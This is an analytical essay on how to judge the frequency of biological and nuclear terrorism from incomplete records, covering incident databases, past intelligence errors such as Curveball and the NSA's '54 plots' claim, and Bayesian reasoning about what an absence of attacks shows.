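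The public can get a skewed picture of foiled plots without anyone being dishonest. Prosecutors announce indictments because courts are public, but they have nothing to announce when a plot ends with a deportation or a quiet warning. Some agencies will also be tempted to publicise a success when their budget is under discussion. In either case, the public does not hear about the investigations that found nothing. JASON described a similar problem in research on prediction, where researchers can still report a success after a hundred attempts with a model that is right 1% of the time. Judging how accurate an agency's suspicions are requires the number of false alarms as well as a list of foiled plots.

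### The nuclear count

The IAEA's system works because it separates basic facts from sensitive ones on the form itself. Part 1 gives the date, place and type of incident, the material, and whether anyone recovered it. Part 2 is a narrative, and the reporting state can restrict who sees it. The form leaves out personal information about the people involved. Access then depends on the reader:

| Reader | What the reader can see |
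|---|---|
| Participating states | Both parts, except narratives that the reporting state has restricted |
| International organisations such as INTERPOL | Part 1 and some analysis |
| The public | Totals and general trends |

A fact sheet of 23 March 2026 gives the latest total, 4,626 incidents from 1993 to the end of 2025, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). NEI Magazine reports that a link to trafficking or malicious use was confirmed or likely in 359 of these incidents (nearly 8%), absent or unlikely in 3,147, and impossible to determine in the remaining 1,120 because the reports lacked enough information.

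The undecided group is three times as large as the malicious one, so the true number of malicious incidents on file could be anywhere from about 359 to 1,479. That range is wide, but outsiders can at least see it. The figure of 359 is not a count of terrorist plots, because it includes scams in which somebody offers harmless material as radioactive.

The totals depend heavily on who reports. Membership is voluntary, and members have no duty to report. In 2025, 34 of the 145 participating states reported 236 incidents, up from 147 the year before, and the IAEA attributes the rise to late reports of older cases. The totals also jumped in 2006 and 2007 because one country changed its reporting practice. Better detection raises the totals too. The IAEA (2019) noted that reports of stray material rose between 2003 and 2005 as more radiation detectors were installed at borders and scrapyards. The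 official list was incomplete in its early years. It had about 540 incidents up to December 2003, and the IAEA acknowledged several hundred more known from other sources.

A database of this kind cannot count undetected cases. The IAEA states that it does not know how many illegal sales succeeded and therefore cannot describe the black market accurately. But it publishes enough about participation and reporting habits for readers to question an apparent trend, while government press releases about foiled plots do not give readers enough information to do so.

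### A biological equivalent

The United Nations has tried to build something similar for biology. In 2006 the General Assembly invited the UN system to develop a single database of biological incidents, to complement one on biological crimes that INTERPOL was considering. By 2009 there was a reporting form and a pilot version that governments could test (United Nations, 2009). The pilot sorted incidents into natural, accidental and deliberate. The deliberate category ranged from illegal possession to mass killing, so many foiled plots would have qualified. The project does not seem to have given researchers a usable public total, since Righetti was still relying on Wikipedia for ricin cases in 2025.

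A biological count would be harder to run than the nuclear one. Radioactive material sets off detectors, and its legal owners are supposed to account for it. Dangerous microbes also occur in nature, so investigators can't tell from an outbreak alone whether someone caused it. The United Nations gives the example of a man who caught inhaled anthrax in 2006. Inhaled anthrax is so rare that health officials and police investigated together, and they traced it to the animal hides he worked with. An outbreak of rabbit fever in a conflict area around 2000 also raised suspicions of an attack, until investigators concluded that rodents had spread it through food or water.

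This problem is smaller for foiled plots than for outbreaks. A register limited to police cases would start from a suspect and would not need to explain every unusual illness. It would miss attacks that everyone mistook for natural disease, as every existing list does. A register could also work without an agreed definition of a biological incident, which the UN project lacked too. The IAEA ran its database for twenty years before its members agreed on a definition of trafficking.

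Finding a host for the register may be more difficult. The IAEA already had staff, money and a working relationship with nuclear regulators. The Biological Weapons Convention has only a support unit inside the UN's disarmament office. UNODC (2020), the UN's office on drugs and crime, also notes that the convention is not a counter-terrorism instrument as such, because its drafters had states in mind. INTERPOL would be a more natural choice for police cases. Whoever hosted it, the register would probably hold few genuine attempts and many white-powder letters, so the host would have to count hoaxes separately from the start.

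Many states would probably report nothing, so the first totals would be far too low. The totals would still be useful if the host published its counting rule and the number of states that reported, because researchers could then estimate how much was missing.

### Releasing part of the record

Governments that won't join an international register can still publish part of what they know, for example by declassifying old cases after a fixed delay. The delay removes the objection about trials and weakens the one about sources, since informants retire and methods go out of date. It does not make technical details safe, because information can become more hazardous as the technology needed to use it gets cheaper, as Lewis and colleagues note. A sensible release would therefore describe how a plot came to light and ended, and leave out what the plotters were making. A twenty-year-old file is good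 for testing old claims about the threat, but it is less useful for estimating how many people are attempting biological terrorism now.

Aggregate counts take less work to produce and are more current. A country with few cases could publish a total every five years, which would avoid most of the risk to sources. The agency would need to define a foiled plot before counting, so that it couldn't change the definition to suit the result. It should also give separate totals for cases that led to convictions, cases in which the intention remained unclear, and investigations that found nothing. Readers could then choose a strict or a generous count.

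Readers would still have to trust the agency's count, but reviewers with security clearances could check it. JASON's members, for example, read classified as well as public material for *Rare Events*, and the Department of Defense approved the report for public release. A similar panel could compare a published count with the files and announce only whether the two agree. However, the agency would control what the panel sees, and readers who distrust the agency may not trust reviewers it has cleared. An audited count would still be much better evidence than a series of press releases, and it would reveal hardly more about any particular plot.

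Sharing data with academics, as JASON recommended, would go further than having a panel confirm a total, because independent researchers could rerun the analysis on the same data. JASON argued that a field improves only when they can do this, since investigators can honestly fool themselves. In 2009, JASON had trouble obtaining the datasets behind published results and found only one collection of terrorist incidents that seemed open to everyone. Another widely used collection had closed the year before, when its funding ended.

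Sharing case files with universities would raise most of the same objections about sources and foreign partners, so it would probably have to begin with old or edited files. Some useful data need no declassification. JASON pointed out that opinion polls and public statements often provide evidence about motives.

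## How accurate secret assessments have proved

Secret files can improve public estimates only if they are accurate. Outsiders have been able to check a few secret assessments, usually because a war, a trial or a leak exposed the facts. The assessments erred in both directions. US intelligence agencies underestimated al-Qaida's biological programme in Afghanistan, and a year later they described an Iraqi programme that did not exist.

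Analysts can be wrong, and officials can claim more in public than the analysts believe. A reviewer who reads the files will usually catch an exaggerated public claim, but may repeat a mistake already in the files.

### Al-Qaida's programme in Afghanistan

The best-documented underestimate appears in the WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005). President George W. Bush set up the commission to find out why US intelligence had been wrong about Iraq's weapons. He also asked it to compare what the agencies believed about al-Qaida before the October 2001 invasion of Afghanistan with what they learned afterwards from captured documents, prisoners and abandoned sites.

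Before the war, the agencies knew that al-Qaida members had trained in crude methods, and judged that the group had "probably" acquired at least a small quantity of a far more dangerous agent. They also knew of a facility where the group might be able to produce such agents, but had no evidence that anyone was using it for that. The commission's *Case Study* on al-Qaida in Afghanistan concluded that the programme was more advanced than the agencies had thought. It was extensive and well organised, had run for two years before September 2001, and was spread over several sites. One counterterrorism official admitted that the agencies had "entirely missed" its size and scope, and might still not have understood it without a few papers found in Afghanistan.

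The commission qualified this finding. It judged that the agencies had been right about al-Qaida's limited ability to cause mass casualties, and Lumpkin noted in *Al Qaeda's Bio Weapons*, a news report on the findings, that al-Qaida had no functioning weapon. The commission was also unsure how reliable the reports were that al-Qaida had obtained several biological agents, possibly as early as 1999, and was equipped for limited production.

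The public version of the report calls the main agent "Agent X". According to Lumpkin, the commission withheld the name so that al-Qaida would not learn what the US government knew. Without the name, outsiders will find it hard to resolve a disagreement between the commission and Milton Leitenberg, who had studied declassified documents about the same programme. Leitenberg (2005) concluded in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* that al-Qaida had apparently neither obtained a pathogen nor begun laboratory work, but the commission had seen reports that the group had isolated cultures of Agent X. Leitenberg later described the project as an attempt to obtain anthrax. Lumpkin could not tell whether Agent X was anthrax, so the two accounts may contradict each other or partly describe different work.

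The commission saw far more material than Leitenberg did, so its account of the programme's size deserves more weight. That makes it harder to argue that al-Qaida had got almost nowhere in four years. The commission was unsure whether the group ever had a dangerous microbial culture, so that question remains open.

The agencies missed so much mainly because they had failed to get sources inside al-Qaida. Their analysts also worked in separate groups that seldom shared information. In 2000 some specialists in state weapons programmes thought that their colleagues in counterterrorism were exaggerating the threat. They reasoned that a terrorist group would not have the technology, nor Afghanistan the infrastructure. Sceptics about biological terrorism still make much the same argument. It was correct as a prediction that al-Qaida would not have a mass-casualty weapon, but it was a poor guide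 to how hard the group was trying to get one.

Some correct assessments also rested on very little evidence. The analysts' most serious judgement was that Osama bin Laden did not have a nuclear device, and nothing found in Afghanistan contradicted it. But the commission found that they had reached this judgement without any hard data, so their success is weak evidence that they would judge the next such question correctly.

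### Iraq and Curveball

The Iraq case is useful because investigators later reconstructed, almost step by step, how the agencies came to believe in weapons that did not exist. It reveals little about what terrorists can do, because it concerned a state's supposed weapons.

In a joint estimate in October 2002, the US agencies said they had "high confidence" that Iraq possessed biological weapons. They thought most parts of its programme were larger and more advanced than before the 1991 Gulf War. After the invasion of 2003, the Iraq Survey Group, which led the search for the weapons, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stocks in 1991 and 1992. It found no sign of the mobile factories that had been the most alarming part of the estimate. Two captured trailers were almost certainly built to produce hydrogen.

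The belief in mobile factories depended almost entirely on one Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball. The commission's *Case Study* on Iraq reports that he spoke to a foreign intelligence service, which would not let the Americans question him but passed on what he said. The US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001 without trying to check whether he was truthful, because its collectors thought that was the analysts' job. CIA analysts found the reports detailed and technically plausible, and the reports fitted what the analysts already believed.

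CIA officers questioned him in March 2004, a year after the invasion, and he could not explain the discrepancies in his story. He had claimed to have been present at an accident in 1998 that killed 12 workers, but travel records showed that he was outside Iraq then. The CIA suspected that he had made up the story to gain asylum.

The 2002 estimate attributed its claim about the mobile factories to multiple sources. Besides Curveball, there were three, who had supplied one report each. One later retracted his story. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already declared another a fabricator in May 2002, but it never recalled his report, and analysts went on using it. Several independent witnesses can make a claim very probable because their likelihood ratios multiply, but Curveball's reports were not independent of each other. If his first report made the factories somewhat more probable, the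 next 99 added very little, because a source whom people believe will keep talking as readily if he is lying as if he is honest.

Analysts also explained away evidence against him. Satellite images showed a wall across the path that the mobile factories were supposed to take, but some analysts suggested the Iraqis had put up a temporary structure to deceive the satellites. A CIA memorandum argued that years of fruitless searches by United Nations inspectors "indicate they are well hidden".

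This reasoning is mistaken however good the Iraqis were at hiding things. Suppose that an inspection would miss the factories 70% of the time if they existed, and would always find nothing if they did not. A fruitless inspection then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7, so it makes the factories less probable. Five independent fruitless inspections would reduce a probability of 75% to about 34%. If the factories were impossible to find, the ratio would be 1 and the inspections would not change the probability. A fruitless inspection could make the factories more probable only if inspectors were more likely to find nothing when the factories existed than when they did not.

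The analysts had reason to suspect concealment. Before the Gulf War, they had estimated that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent, but in 1995 Iraq admitted making about 30,000. The commission accepted that it was reasonable to start by assuming that Iraq was hiding weapons again. But the analysts overcorrected for having badly underestimated Iraq before. They had already taken its history of deception into account in that starting assumption, and they used it again to dismiss each new piece of contrary evidence.

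Some people in the CIA had doubts about Curveball, but these did not reach the officials who needed to hear them. In autumn 2002 a representative of the foreign intelligence service told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator, and added that the service would deny this publicly to avoid embarrassment. The division chief did not think the warning very important because he assumed there was other evidence. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, used Curveball's claims at the United Nations in February 2003 without hearing of the doubts. The WMD Commission found no indication that the agencies had distorted the evidence, and said they had told the president what they believed.

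### The London ricin case

In January 2003 police raided a flat in north London, and the British government announced that they had found traces of ricin there. In the same speech to the United Nations, Powell cited a British poison cell as part of an alleged network linking Iraq to al-Qaida.

A quick test at the flat had indicated ricin, but there was none. A government laboratory contradicted the result within days, but the police were reportedly told that the laboratory had confirmed it. Most of the public learned that there was no ricin only when the trial ended in April 2005. The jury convicted one man of conspiring to cause a public nuisance with poisons or explosives and acquitted four others.

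Leitenberg, in *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism*, dismisses all accounts of al-Qaida offshoots producing ricin in Britain, France or Iraq as "spurious". He is right that no ricin was produced in London. But one man's conviction suggests he was planning something, so a careful researcher might still count the case as a foiled attempt by an individual. The government was wrong about the substance, and the idea of a wider cell did not hold up at trial.

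The mistake began like a false alarm over white powder, with a fallible test that people took as proof. It lasted because few people outside the investigation could see the laboratory's result, and those who could had to protect a trial. A claim made in January 2003 could therefore influence a debate about war two years before a court corrected it.

### The 54 plots

The clearest example of a public claim that went further than the secret files supported comes from a dispute over electronic surveillance, and it concerned terrorism in general. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents about two secret programmes. One collected Americans' phone records in bulk, and the other intercepted the communications of foreigners abroad. Officials defended both programmes by saying they had prevented attacks. The agency's director, Keith Alexander,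 told Congress that they had prevented more than 50 plots worldwide and promised lawmakers the details in classified form, according to *NSA Chief*, a Defense Department news story (Simeone, 2013).

The number soon became 54. The Daily Herald's *Surveillance prevented 54 terror cases, NSA says* reported Alexander's breakdown of the cases into 42 plots and 12 people who had given material support to terrorist groups. Only 13 of the 54 cases had a link to the United States. ProPublica's *How the NSA's Claim on Thwarted Terrorist Plots Has Spread* reported that Alexander usually said surveillance had "contributed to our understanding" of these cases, but an NSA slideshow with his name on it credited surveillance with foiling 54 plots. At least six members of Congress and several news organisations made similar claims.

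Under questioning by Senator Patrick Leahy that October, Alexander agreed that the 54 cases were not all plots and that only 13 had a US connection, according to the transcript in emptywheel's *The Scandal of Lying about "Thwarted" "Plots" Started 4 Years Ago*. The Washington Times (2013) reported that Alexander credited the phone records with stopping only one plot, or perhaps two.

New America's *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?*, a think-tank report from January 2014, then tried to check the claim against public records. It examined how investigations began in the cases of 225 people linked to or inspired by al-Qaida. The phone records had started at most 1.8% of the cases, and the foreign programme had played a role in 4.4%. Most investigations began with informants, tips from the public and other traditional methods. In 28% of the cases, the public record did not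 show how the investigation began. Even if NSA surveillance had started all of those, its share would have been only about 35%.

Wittes (2014), in *A Critique of the New America Foundation's Recent NSA Report*, objected that this was the wrong place to look. The NSA is a foreign intelligence agency, so its successes may lead to an arrest abroad or a disrupted network rather than a charge in an American court. Prosecutors also avoid using its material as evidence, so the record may not show its part in a case. Alexander's figures support the objection, because 41 of his 54 cases had no link to the United States, and most of these would be missing from New America's list.

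The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, had access to the secret evidence. Medine (2014) explains in *Statement of David Medine* that the board received classified briefings and documents from the agencies and let them check its facts, but did not show them its conclusions. It could not identify any threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to an investigation. In seven years, the records had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway.

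The board reached a very different conclusion about the foreign programme. The Washington Times (2014) reported that the programme had supported existing investigations in about 20 of the cases the board reviewed, and had first led investigators to unknown terrorists or plots in about 30. New America had therefore been right about the phone records, and Wittes had been right that American court cases would understate what the NSA achieved abroad. The newspaper also reported that the programme had stopped about 55 plots. That is more than the roughly 50 cases in its account of the review, so the figure may again be a count of cases in which surveillance played some part.

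### What an official's word is worth

The public usually hears a vaguer claim than Alexander's, such as "we have stopped attacks you do not know about". How much this should change anyone's mind depends on how much more likely officials would be to say it if they had stopped many plots than if they had stopped few. If those probabilities were 0.9 and 0.6, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that officials had stopped many plots should then raise that to 60%, and someone who started at 20% should raise it to about 27%.

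The ratio is low even if officials never lie, because the statement is true whether they have stopped three attacks or three hundred. Officials may also be sincerely mistaken, as the agencies were about Iraq. Hearing the statement from ten officials adds little if they all rely on the same briefing, just as Curveball's reports all relied on one man.

An independent audit can provide much stronger evidence than official statements. Suppose that auditors with access to the files reach the right answer 90% of the time, whichever answer that is. The table compares the two for somebody who starts with a probability of 50%. All the probabilities are invented.

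| What the public hears | Probability if many plots | Probability if few plots | Likelihood ratio | New probability of many plots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials say they have stopped unknown attacks | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Officials say nothing | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 20% |
| Auditors report many plots | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 90% |
| Auditors report few plots | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 10% |

On these figures, silence is more informative than the official claim. If officials nearly always mention their successes when they have many, their silence is evidence that they don't have many. That evidence would be much weaker in a country whose agencies never discuss their work.

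If the audit came after the official statement, a report of many plots would raise the probability from 60% to 93%, and a report of few would lower it to 14%. This assumes that the auditors' errors are unrelated to the officials', which is only partly true because both depend on the same files. An auditor reading the al-Qaida files in 2000 could not have found the programme the agencies had missed. An auditor reading the Iraq files in 2002 would have had a better chance of spotting the agencies' mistake, because the files showed that nearly all the evidence for mobile factories came from a man no American agency had been allowed to question.

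Auditors also have to be willing to disagree with the agency. If they endorsed all its claims, whether or not they were true, their endorsement would not be evidence for any of them. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is more credible because it judged one NSA programme unfavourably and another favourably within six months.

Officials who want the public to believe them without an audit can make claims that are easier to check. Alexander's number turned out to be misleading, but Leahy could question it because it came with a breakdown. A senator can ask much less about a claim that refers only to unspecified attacks.

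### Exaggeration or surprise

Leitenberg sees the record as a long history of exaggeration beginning in 1986. His main evidence about governments concerns state programmes. Official US statements put the number of countries with offensive biological weapons programmes at 10 in 1989, 12 in 1997 and 13 in 2001. Later assessments cut the number by at least a third and were much vaguer about the remaining countries. Leitenberg thinks the true number was probably four or five through the 1970s and 1980s, and that it never rose much.

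Leitenberg finds the same pattern in statements about terrorists. In July 2008 a Department of Homeland Security official told Congress that a large biological attack was within terrorists' reach. That December a national commission on weapons of mass destruction and terrorism accepted intelligence estimates that terrorists' capabilities were rudimentary. In his view, people who issue such warnings describe how badly an attack could hurt the country and present this vulnerability as evidence that somebody could carry one out.

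Leitenberg directs this charge mostly at politicians, officials and outside experts, and largely exempts the intelligence agencies' own testimony. If he is right, the secret files may be less alarming than the speeches. The surveillance case fits this view, since the public claims went further than the evidence behind them. Iraq is a counterexample, because the agencies themselves were wrong.

His evidence about state programmes is weaker than it looks, because analysts whom Iraq had embarrassed had every reason to write more cautiously afterwards. A lower estimate after 2003 may partly reflect that caution, so it doesn't prove that the earlier numbers were wrong. The earlier numbers may have been biased too, since Iraq had fooled analysts before 1991 and given them reason to write more boldly. He also relied on public indications when he stated that no group had resumed al-Qaida's work,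 but al-Qaida's own project had produced almost no such indications before the war.

The opposite reading is that people who have been surprised so often should assume there is more than they can see. The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history in violation of a treaty it had ratified, and the United States discovered its scale only between 1989 and 1992. Iraq had made about thirty times as much agent as the agencies thought possible. Nobody outside Aum Shinrikyo had recognised its biological attacks, and al-Qaida's programme was bigger than analysts knew. The commission came close to this reading when it warned that another intelligence failure might have followed if al-Qaida had been able to continue its work.

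The Soviet and Iraqi cases are weaker evidence about terrorism, because a state can give a secret programme laboratories, money and police protection that few terrorist groups have. Analysts who assume more than the evidence shows also have no clear point at which to stop, and such assumptions led to serious errors about Iraq in 2002. The scale of al-Qaida's effort in Afghanistan surprised analysts, but their judgement that the group could not yet cause mass casualties held up. Errors in both directions are a much stronger reason to widen the range of an estimate than to raise it.

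These cases cannot be used to calculate how often secret assessments are wrong, because they are not a random sample. The assessments of Afghanistan could be checked because the United States invaded the country, and the commission on Iraq existed because the error had helped to start a war. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviewed the phone records at the request of senators after Snowden's leak. Correct assessments seldom attract this much attention. The commission's chapter on Libya, which includes a section called "The Underpinnings of Success", is far less famous than Curveball.

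This selection can make good analysts look bad. Suppose that 90% of secret assessments are right, and that the public can eventually check half of the wrong ones but only 5% of the right ones. Of every hundred assessments, the public would check about five wrong ones and four or five right ones, and would conclude that the agencies are right only about half the time. Selection can also hide errors, because an agency may overlook a small group that no invasion, trial or leak ever exposes.

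## What the absence of attacks does and does not show

At a press conference in June 2002, Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, said of Iraq's weapons that "the absence of evidence is not the evidence of absence". *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) uses the remark as an example of an old slogan that is usually false if somebody has looked for the evidence.

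Most of the evidence about biological terrorism is that there have been few attacks and the public hears of few plots. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the public would have been to hear of any others.

### When silence counts as evidence

Suppose the question is whether terrorists made a biological attempt last year. If they did, the public would have heard of it with probability *v*, so the probability of silence is 1 − *v*. If they did not, silence is certain, leaving false reports aside. The likelihood ratio is therefore

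P(silence, if there was an attempt) / P(silence, if there was none) = 1 − *v*

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that an attempt was made, and *v* is the probability that they would hear about it if it was. If they hear nothing, their estimate should fall to 9% if *v* is 0.9, but only to 47% if *v* is 0.1. Hearing nothing never makes an attempt more probable, and it leaves the probability unchanged only if *v* is zero.

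Stephens gives the example of a cabin in the snow. If there are no bear tracks outside, a bear has probably not visited. But if a friend covers up every bear track, the absence of tracks is no evidence either way. Plotters who work in secret and agencies that classify their arrests similarly keep evidence out of the public record, though not all of it. Stephens adds that somebody has to be looking for the evidence. Nobody in Tokyo was looking for anthrax attacks in the summer of 1993, so the lack of reports was almost worthless as evidence that none had happened.

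A source's silence is informative only if the source would have reported the fact. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg calls this *epistemic coverage*, a concept that *The epistemology of absence-based inference* explains and develops. Newspapers reliably report attacks that kill people but often miss plots that end in a deportation.

Another philosopher, Elliott Sober, worked out the probabilities in 2009. According to Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Sober holds that finding nothing is strong evidence of absence only where finding something was very likely. In other cases it is such weak evidence that people treat it as none, and the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, though false, does little harm.

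Ignoring small differences is safe for one possible attempt, but not for many. Suppose someone claims there were a hundred attempts, each with a 1% chance of becoming known. The probability that none became known is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The geologist Dugald Bell, whom an 1895 paper credited with the slogan, reasoned similarly himself two years later. Brewer reports that Bell argued that the sea had never covered the country, because it would have left traces in "innumerable localities" and geologists had found very few.

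In *Objective Evidence and Absence*, Strevens (2008) raises a harder problem in reply to Sober. After a fruitless search for a fossil, everyone can agree that the animal is a little less likely to have existed, but they may still disagree about whether it never existed or the diggers haven't looked hard enough. The answer depends on the chance of finding such a fossil, which depends on where the animal lived, how it died and what happened to its bones. Scientists have to guess at most of this, and their guesses differ. Finding a fossil is much more decisive, because it proves that the animal existed however unlikely the find was.

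Likewise, one sound conviction for a terrorist plot proves that attempts happen, whatever the value of *v*, but the meaning of a quiet decade depends on *v*, which nobody has measured. Strevens presents the strict view, that silence is never scientific evidence, as an interpretation of what statisticians mean by the slogan, and concedes that it may go too far. Here it does, because people who disagree about *v* can still work out what the record implies for each value and rule out some combinations.

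Brewer's own objection to Sober uses an example from geology. Certain rocks may form only where one of the Earth's plates slides under another, and almost none are known from before about a billion years ago. Some geologists conclude that the plates were not moving for much of that earlier time. Others reply that erosion or a hotter planet destroyed the rocks. Brewer argues that geologists should treat the absence as evidence, even though such old rocks were never very likely to survive, because this makes both sides state and test their assumptions about what destroys rocks.

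That is a good reason to do research, but it does not make the silence stronger evidence. Brewer's advice is still useful in studying biological terrorism. Anyone who believes there are many hidden plots should say whether they are recorded in classified files, were tried in local courts under other charges, or are known only to the plotters. A reviewer with a security clearance could check the files, and a patient researcher could check the court records.

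### The arithmetic of an empty record

To apply this reasoning to several years, let terrorists make attempts at an average rate of *λ* a year, independently of each other, and let the public hear of each one with probability *v*. Visible attempts then happen at a rate of *λv* a year, and the expected number in *T* years is *λvT*. Now divide the *T* years into *n* intervals, so short that none contains more than one visible attempt. Each interval has a probability of *λvT*/*n* of containing one, so the probability that all of them are empty is (1 − *λvT*/*n*) multiplied by itself *n* times. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches

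P(none seen in *T* years) = exp(−*λvT*)

where exp(−*x*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power −*x*. If there were one attempt a year and the public heard of one in ten, the probability of 25 years with no visible attempt would be exp(−2.5), or about 8%.

The formula also gives an upper limit on the rate. A high rate is hard to believe if it would have made the silence very improbable, and statisticians often draw the line at 5%. Since exp(−3) is very close to 0.05, the limit is the rate at which *λvT* equals 3:

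upper 95% limit on *λ* = 3/(*vT*)

This is the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a version of it to surgeons for complications they have not yet seen. It takes the form 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of patients treated without the complication and is above 30. For 25 years without a publicly known attempt, the limit is 0.12 attempts a year if the public hears of every attempt, and 1.2 if it hears of one in ten.

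The rule of three gives an upper limit on the risk, which people sometimes mistake for an estimate. Quigley, Revie and Dawson's *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* uses the example of a hypothetical hospital that puts 100 low-risk patients in ordinary beds without heart monitors and sees no cardiac arrests. The rule gives a risk of up to 3%, but the true risk is probably much closer to zero. The paper suggests 2/(5*n*) as a best estimate, which is 0.4% here. Applied to 25 years in which every attempt would have been visible, with each year counted as one patient, the formula gives a risk of 1.6% a year, less than a seventh of the upper limit.

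Quigley and colleagues also warn that combining several such limits compounds their pessimism. An analyst who multiplies the highest plausible number of attempts by the highest plausible chance of success gets a result much more extreme than a true 95% limit.

The limit does not mean that there is a 95% probability of the true rate being lower. That calculation requires a prior. A convenient one is the gamma distribution with both parameters set to 1, or Gamma(1,1), which has a mean of one attempt a year and makes low rates more probable than high ones. Its density at *λ* is exp(−*λ*). Multiplying this by the probability of silence gives

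exp(−*λ*) × exp(−*λvT*) = exp(−*λ*(1 + *vT*))

Apart from a constant, this is another gamma distribution, with a mean of 1/(1 + *vT*). The table shows the results for 25 years with no visible attempt. The last column repeats the calculation for a similar prior with a mean of ten attempts a year.

| Visibility (*v*) | Upper 95% limit, attempts per year | New mean, starting from 1 a year | New mean, starting from 10 a year |
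|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| 0.01 | 12 | 0.8 | 2.9 |

If every attempt is visible, two people whose estimates start tenfold apart end up with practically the same estimate. If only one attempt in a hundred is visible, the empty record reduces the lower estimate from 1 to 0.8, and the higher one is still more than three times as large, a difference that comes entirely from their priors.

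These figures are illustrations, because the real record includes the anthrax letters, the restaurant poisonings in Oregon and a number of arrests. Analysts can learn more from those cases than from the periods between them.

The choice of period can also mislead. Olvera counts no fatal biological attacks by terrorists in the 25 years since the anthrax letters, but that is partly because the period starts just after an attack. A fairer description is one fatal attack in about forty years. With one event instead of none, the upper limit is about 4.7/*T*, which again comes to 0.12 a year.

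### What the lack of a mass-casualty attack shows

Although *v* may be low for attempts, it is close to 1 for an attack that kills hundreds of people. Doctors would notice the illness, even if investigators were slow to recognise an attack or mistook it for a natural outbreak. No terrorist is known to have killed that many people with a biological agent since at least 1960, when Tucker's count begins. With no known attacks of this size in 66 years, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.045 a year, or one every 22 years.

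The absence of attacks is direct evidence about how often biological terrorism succeeded under past conditions. Secret files on foiled plots would not change that evidence, because a plot the police stopped is not a successful attack.

A long enough period without an attack can be strong evidence against a high estimate of the risk. Mueller and Stewart, in *Terrorism and Bathtubs*, recall that in 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20% a year. If he was right, the probability of getting through the next eleven years without one was about 9%. At 1% a year, it would have been about 90%. The eleven years without an explosion therefore favour the lower estimate by about ten to one.

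Bill Frist's prediction that a biological attack was inevitable did even worse, because it did not allow for a decade without one. The prediction was still wrong even if good defences explain why there was no attack.

The record is much weaker evidence about the rate of very rare events. If the true rate of mass-casualty attacks were 0.005 a year, the probability of 66 years without one would be 72%. If it were 0.001, the probability would be 94%. An attack-free record is therefore only 1.3 times as likely under the lower rate, although the higher rate is five times as large. If each attack killed a million people, the higher rate would mean an average of 4,000 more deaths a year.

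Some critics of Mueller and Stewart argue that the death toll from terrorism depends so heavily on a few extreme events that even fifty years of data may not be enough to forecast it. Mueller and Stewart reply that deaths from tornadoes can also vary twentyfold from year to year, and people still analyse them. The comparison is fair for shootings and bombings, which have happened often enough to show how their death tolls vary, but it does not help with mass-casualty biological attacks by terrorists, because there are none to analyse.

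### Two worlds with the same risk

The lack of successful attacks does not show how much of the safety came from interception. This depends on the number of hidden attempts. The two imaginary worlds described earlier become more realistic if attempts can also fail by themselves. If *s* is the share of attempts that succeed when nobody intercepts them, then

successful attacks per year = *λ* × (1 − *f*) × *s*

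In the quieter world, terrorists make one attempt every ten years, nobody intercepts any, and 5% succeed. In the busier world, they make five attempts a year, the authorities intercept 90%, and 1% of the rest succeed.

| | Quieter world | Busier world |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year (*λ*) | 0.1 | 5 |
| Interception rate (*f*) | 0% | 90% |
| Success rate without interception (*s*) | 5% | 1% |
| Successful attacks per year | 0.005 | 0.005 |
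| The same, if the busier world's interception rate falls to 80% | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| The same, if *s* rises to 10% in both worlds instead | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Both worlds average one successful attack every 200 years and have an 88% chance of going 25 years without one, so 25 years without a successful attack is not evidence for one world over the other.

Weaker defences matter only in the world with more attempts, where a fall in interception from 90% to 80% doubles the risk by letting twice as many attempts through. A government that saw only the record of successful attacks could not tell whether cutting an interception programme would make no difference or double the risk.

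If attacks became easier, the risk would also rise by different amounts in the two worlds. If 10% of unintercepted attempts succeeded in both, the risk would double in the quieter world but rise tenfold in the busier one, where many more people have been trying and failing. So two countries with the same safe history can face very different risks from the same change in technology.

The public record would again distinguish the two worlds if attempts sometimes became known. Over 25 years, the quieter world has an average of 2.5 attempts and the busier one has 125. If the public hears of one attempt in ten, the probability that it hears of none is 78% in the quieter world and about four in a million in the busier one. If it hears of only one in a hundred, the probabilities are 98% and 29%, so hearing of none would still be more than three times as likely in the quieter world.

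The Maryland data contain 130 biological cases, or nearly four a year worldwide. Some may have been too feeble to count as real attempts, but the list is still hard to reconcile with a world with only one attempt per decade. It does not show how many of those plots would have succeeded if the police had not intervened.

### Few terrorists or good defences

A similar dispute exists about terrorism in general. Brookings' *Why aren't Americans more resilient in the face of terrorism?* describes the reason for the low death toll in the United States as "hotly debated" and gives three possibilities: successful defence at home, aggressive action abroad, and a small number of incompetent terrorists.

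Mueller and Stewart think the main reason is that there are few terrorists. They count 124 plots by Islamist extremists against the United States from September 2001 to the end of 2017, excluding the 11 September attacks. The authorities stopped 97. Of the 27 that went ahead in some form, ten killed people, for an average of about six deaths a year. Mueller and Stewart describe most of the plotters as naive and disorganised, and estimate that if nobody had stopped the 97 plots, 12 or perhaps 18 people a year might have died.

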